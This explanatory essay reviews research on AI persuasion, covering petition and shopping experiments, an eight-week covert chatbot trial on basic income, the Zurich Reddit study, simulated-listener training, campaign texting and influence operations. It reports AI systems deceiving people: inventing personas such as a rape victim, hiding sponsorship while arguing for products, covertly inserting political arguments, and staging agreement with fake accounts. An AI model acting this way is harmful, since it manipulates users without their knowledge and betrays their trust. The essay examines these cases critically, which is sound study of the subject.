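The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, but with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The comparison of instructions is stronger evidence. Telling the AI to present facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures,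 at 16.2 points. A mixture of strategies, including asking for small commitments and planning when to act, reached 23.7 points.

One reason is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A supporter may have little room to move on an opinion scale but not yet have signed anything. So even if opinion change levels off, the effect on action may not.

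Greater trust does not guarantee more action either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. Signing a petition is also a small act, and these participants were paid to listen. The same limits apply to the contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

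The largest effects on behaviour come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a free ebook from a real catalogue. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column shows how well people identified the promoted books; anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

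| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Identified them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot argued for a book. People who heard its arguments kept their book instead of taking a dollar about as often as people in the other groups, so they seem to have wanted what they chose. Most people probably had no strong view of the books beforehand, which makes their choice much easier to influence than an opinion on immigration. The chatbot also controlled which books people heard about.

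Neither study suggests that model size has much effect on whether people act. Effects on petitions were broadly similar across models, and the five frontier models in the shopping experiment showed no significant differences. But only about 80 people used each model under each kind of promotion, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 10 percentage points.

### What an agent could add

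An AI agent is a model that can carry out a series of steps with tools, such as searching the web, posting messages and checking the results. It could research an issue before arguing about it, and might find more true facts than the model remembers. It could also choose whom to approach. If it found an audience in which three times as many people reply, its average effect on everyone it contacts would triple, even if its arguments were no more persuasive.

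Testing messages could increase persuasion more than making the model larger. In the 2024 experiment on static messages, the effects of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, even after allowing for the issue and the model. Suppose an agent shows 20 messages to 200 people each and keeps the one that performs best. It would gain about 5.6 points over sending a message at random, by the formula for choosing among replies and assuming a standard deviation of 25 points in people's answers. A tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points. If a good model's messages vary only half as much, the gain from testing falls to about 2 points. The agent would also need to survey people's opinions, because messages that entertain without persuading may still get clicks and likes.

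An agent with many accounts could stage agreement. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people talked with one AI that tried to persuade them and another that played a fellow listener. They changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded during the conversation, and more still if all three had done an icebreaker session first. Telling people that others agree had worked no better than the basic instruction in the 2025 experiments, so the effect may come from seeing someone change their mind.

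None of these additions by itself requires a larger model. A small model can write 20 messages, but running a whole campaign takes general ability, because the agent has to plan, notice mistakes and keep going for weeks. Such campaigns could therefore keep getting more persuasive as AI improves at other work, even if its arguments get no better.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the forum r/changemyview without their knowledge or consent. They posted replies written by AI models, including GPT-4o, from anonymous accounts. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more successfully than 98% of real users.

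In its replies, the AI invented life stories, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People who came to discuss their views honestly could not consent to the experiment or know that the experiences were made up, and some may have changed their minds because of these stories. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

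Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie. That is a fair point about the danger, but the result can't show how much of the persuasion came from the AI's arguments and how much from the false identities, which a human could also have invented. The forum's users also ask to have their minds changed, and many of the people in the comparison may have put little effort into their replies. The percentile doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it isn't evidence of whether larger ones persuade better.

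### Practising on simulated listeners

In 2021, Barnes described a kind of training that relies on paying people for practice conversations. A language model playing the listener costs far less and replies immediately. If it reacted as people do, developers could train AI to persuade with the kind of fast feedback that has helped AI improve at mathematics.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue for claims taken from Anthropic's persuasion study and several debate sites. The listener was another model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which picked one of seven positions on each claim before and after the argument. The persuader was rewarded for how far the listener's position moved. More capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 moved it further. But after reinforcement learning, a model with only 3 billion parameters did about as well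 as much larger ones, and its gains carried over to other simulated listeners.

Success in persuading these simulated listeners is weak evidence that a model can persuade people. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge whether the simulated listener's reactions were reasonable, but did not test whether the trained model persuaded humans. A reaction can look reasonable even if few people would have it. Training may also teach a model to exploit tendencies that only language models have, and larger models may do better partly because they predict other models better.

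*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with real people, who were asked for their opinion after every message. About half the people barely changed their opinions, while the rest shifted a good deal early on and then partly drifted back. By contrast, an ordinary language model playing the listener moved towards even a naive persuader's position. The researchers then built a simulated listener that tracks several connected beliefs. On a 100-point scale of human likeness, it scored 81, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary model.

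Another language model gave those scores, so they do not prove that the new simulated listener is realistic. Changing the listener also changed which frontier models ranked as most persuasive. An apparent advantage for larger models could therefore disappear with a different simulated listener, and only a trial with people can show whether it is real.

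## Persuasion in ordinary use

In experiments with real people, researchers usually pay participants to discuss a chosen topic with an AI that is trying to change their minds, which guarantees that they encounter its arguments. Someone using a chatbot at home may ask for a recipe, a cover letter and help with a spreadsheet, and never mention politics. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

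### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, file uploads and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks on the platform, such as planning trips, so that they would get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

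| Group | People | August and September 2026 | Final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Chatbot covertly argued against their view on a universal basic income | Chat about autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | One openly persuasive chat about a basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | Chat about autumn |

The stealth chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation. It was to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income where they fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

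The researchers chose a basic income as the topic to give the persuader a good chance. American politicians had said little about it, so many people probably had no settled view, and it comes up easily in conversations about work or money.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) for the single open conversation. On the yes/no version of the question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation shifted them by 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9).

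The stealth effect is barely statistically significant, on a test that checked only for movement in the intended direction. It amounts to 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the same as the average effect of a 2016 presidential campaign advertisement on opinions of a candidate. Weekly surveys, which asked only one of the three questions, showed no clear effect in any week and no upward trend.

### Where the other nine tenths went

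Many people in the stealth group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned a basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. By the end, the share had reached 60%. The chatbot had raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly four times for each person who encountered it.

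If the whole effect came from that 60%, the effect per exposed person was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Some mentions did not argue the assigned side, so the researchers also calculated the effect using only people who heard the assigned argument. Being in the stealth group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives 0.068 standard deviations per person reached (0.000 to 0.136). Missed exposure therefore halved the measured effect, but even after correcting for it, the open conversation was about five times as persuasive.

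Some of the remaining gap probably comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people in the stealth group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. They separately analyzed the 24% of respondents who, within a day of the final survey, had talked about something that gave the chatbot an opening.

| | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
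| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Stealth, people reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Stealth, all people reached | 0.068 |
| Stealth, whole group | 0.034 |

Each step down the table cuts the effect by a factor of 2 to 2.6, and together the steps account for the tenfold gap. The 24-hour figure is the least reliable, because the researchers had not planned this comparison and people who had just discussed money may differ from the rest. The step above it could reflect how little the stealth chatbot said about a basic income. Its sentences naming one came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

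The third of the group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but was no more persuaded. However, an effect proportional to the number of conversations would have produced a difference of only about 0.03 standard deviations between these thirds, and by a rough calculation, the margin of error was nearly three times as large.

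The setting explains the small effect better than weak models do. In a separate test with 1,000 people, full conversations about a basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. In the main trial, a model with arguments 50% more persuasive would have raised the stealth effect only from 0.034 to 0.051, if everything else stayed the same.

### When people had to raise the subject

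An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. It gave the others a balanced account.

The one-sided chatbot moved opinions 0.168 standard deviations further (0.095 to 0.240), about five times the later stealth effect. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it could have been due to chance. The comparison was with a chatbot that also described the benefits of social media, so the full effect of the arguments may have been larger. A chatbot with a hidden instruction can evidently persuade people once they are discussing the relevant subject.

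AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to depend on secrecy, either. People who had the open conversation about a basic income were far more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations), but they still changed their minds.

Users also noticed the stealth version a little. They rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and their actual use didn't measurably fall, but they were earning money by using it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more goodwill. It was easy to notice when xAI's chatbot Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025.

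### What the trial leaves open

Several features of the trial probably made stealth persuasion easier than usual. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion, so a covert persuader would have far fewer openings on the subjects that divide American voters. People also tend to hold firmer views on those subjects. Without the changes to the news digest and home page, reaching the same share of users would have taken about 11 more weeks.

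Other features of the trial may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was mild, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. Participants had used the platform for only four weeks before the trial and knew they might see persuasive material. A company could also make its chatbot lean the same way on many subjects at once, although outsiders would then detect this more easily by sending the chatbot test questions.

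The trial comes closest to testing Altman's 2025 worry that a widely used AI might shift opinion slightly without anyone noticing. Its results make a large shift within two months unlikely on a subject like this one. It cannot show the effects of years of use, and the researchers dropped a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small. A real shift of 1 percentage point among all users could still decide a close election.

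### Campaigns that text first

A political campaign has the opposite problem from a chatbot company. It can choose the subject, but it has to get people to reply.

In 2024, the company Civox made hundreds of thousands of AI phone calls for about a dozen campaigns. According to The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024), fewer than a tenth of people picked up, as with any automated call. Most of those who answered calls from one candidate's campaign hung up within seconds.

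Text messages became the more common method in 2026. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate had a chatbot text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If the chatbot persuaded 20% of those who replied, about the same share as AI persuaded on immigration in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it would have persuaded about 2,000 voters, or fewer than 2 for every 1,000 it texted.

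In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the firm Vector Political gave a higher figure, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But the firm also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, which is again about 1%. The figures may differ because one person can receive several texts and because a reply such as "stop" may not count as a conversation.

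CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a growing number of midterm campaigns experimenting with such chatbots. Tadepalli cites its figures for one campaign, in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. These voters spent longer with the chatbot than participants in most experiments do, but they were at most about 3 in every 1,000 of those targeted and may have been unusually interested in politics.

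All these numbers come from campaigns or companies with a product to sell, and none shows whether anyone's vote changed. They do suggest that a better model would help least in getting people to reply to the first message. A Republican strategist told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends that message, and the AI takes over only if someone answers.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning. The estimate comes from their earlier study of chatbots and democracy, which is also the source of their human figure for the minimum wage. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, or 10,000 with traditional methods.

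That is a useful saving but a modest one, given how cheaply a computer can hold a conversation. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does not remove. A simple formula shows what would change it:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of each conversation / share of people persuaded

Persuasive ability is worth money to a campaign even when attention is scarce, because the cost per persuaded voter is the cost of each conversation divided by the share of people persuaded. If it costs $7.50 to get someone into a conversation and the AI persuades one person in ten, each persuaded voter costs $75. Persuading one in five would halve that to $37.50, and so would halving the cost of each conversation. Making the AI's text free would save little if most of the $7.50 went on finding the listener.

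### What election results can show

Tadepalli looks for the effect of AI in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed minds, the Republicans should have gained from a late swing that polls partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

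The inference is weak, partly because both parties were campaigning and an election result shows only the net effect of everything that influenced voters. If AI advertisements moved 1 voter in 100 towards the Republicans while Democratic canvassing, the news and the economy moved 5 towards the Democrats, the polls would still have missed a Democratic swing. Democrats also used AI, for example in the Wisconsin texts and in a West Virginia congressional campaign that CBS News describes.

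An advertisement that changed someone's mind in September would already have affected the October polls, so its effect would not appear as a late swing. A poll can also be wrong without anyone changing their mind. Polls in the last three weeks had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, but they were on track to win it by about 14. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the error to models of who would turn out to vote.

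*Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes a political scientist who named both late developments and polling error as possible reasons for gaps between polls and results. Some state polling averages were off by more than nine points, and errors that large would hide a 1-point effect from AI. The results make it unlikely that AI produced a huge late swing towards the Republicans, but AI-generated videos are also a very different form of persuasion from the chatbots that beat debaters.

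### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments have strong reasons to use persuasive AI and few scruples about how they use it. OpenAI rates the influence operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look more popular than they were.

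Later operations have had mixed success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert institute, supposedly based in Israel, that published an index favourable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. About six weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a Russian operation in Latin America that the company rated Category 5. This was the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation in the same report had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

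At least one known operation, a Russian one, has now spread, but persuasive text from ChatGPT does not seem to explain its success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) also describes them using it to update their bosses. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the fake research centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT did, however, help make fake leaked documents.

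Even Category 5 describes only how far material travelled, not whether readers believed it. The record is also incomplete and could omit successful operations, because OpenAI can report only the accounts it catches, which excludes operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

### Is attention a limit or a skill?

Simon and Tadepalli both think attention is the main obstacle. Simon says that being persuasive is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is harder, and that shifting an established view is harder still. Simon expects such bottlenecks to limit AI for the foreseeable future. Tadepalli describes experiments as persuasion in "easy mode", partly because participants treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly wrote of their own 2025 results that it was unclear whether people would sustain demanding political conversations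 with AI outside a survey.

The reply rates and the stealth trial support them, though the obstacles differ. Campaigns struggle to get people's attention. A popular chatbot already has it, but people mostly use the chatbot for things other than politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate.

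Neither obstacle exists when people choose to ask a chatbot for help with a decision. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot argued for sponsored books, compared with 22% when they used a search engine. If voters began asking chatbots for political advice as readily as they ask what to read, the stealth trial would be a poor guide to how much a biased chatbot could influence them.

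Linch agrees that AI has had little visible effect so far. In December 2026, Linch placed mid-2026 systems between expert and peak human ability in laboratory settings, but below the median professional in the real world. One reason is that people in persuasion-heavy jobs seem to use AI about as much as other office workers. If AI were as good as professionals at much of this work, Linch would expect them to use it very heavily, as software engineers do.

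Slow adoption could also explain part of this, since a tool can be good before many people trust it enough to use it. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, worked with only 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Some campaigns worry about what voters will think, or that a chatbot will say something horrific in the candidate's name.

The larger disagreement is about the future. Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to go well beyond the best human persuaders before long, which would not require irresistible arguments. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, so on this view a low reply rate partly reflects what AI cannot yet do well, and it might improve. Simon thinks it mostly reflects how little attention people have to give, which a better model cannot increase.

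Both could be partly right, since some human canvassers are much better than others at keeping a conversation going, but none can make everyone listen. Campaigns could test how much of the problem is skill by having AI write the opening text for a random half of voters and people write it for the rest. They would need to survey a random sample of everyone they texted, including those who never replied.
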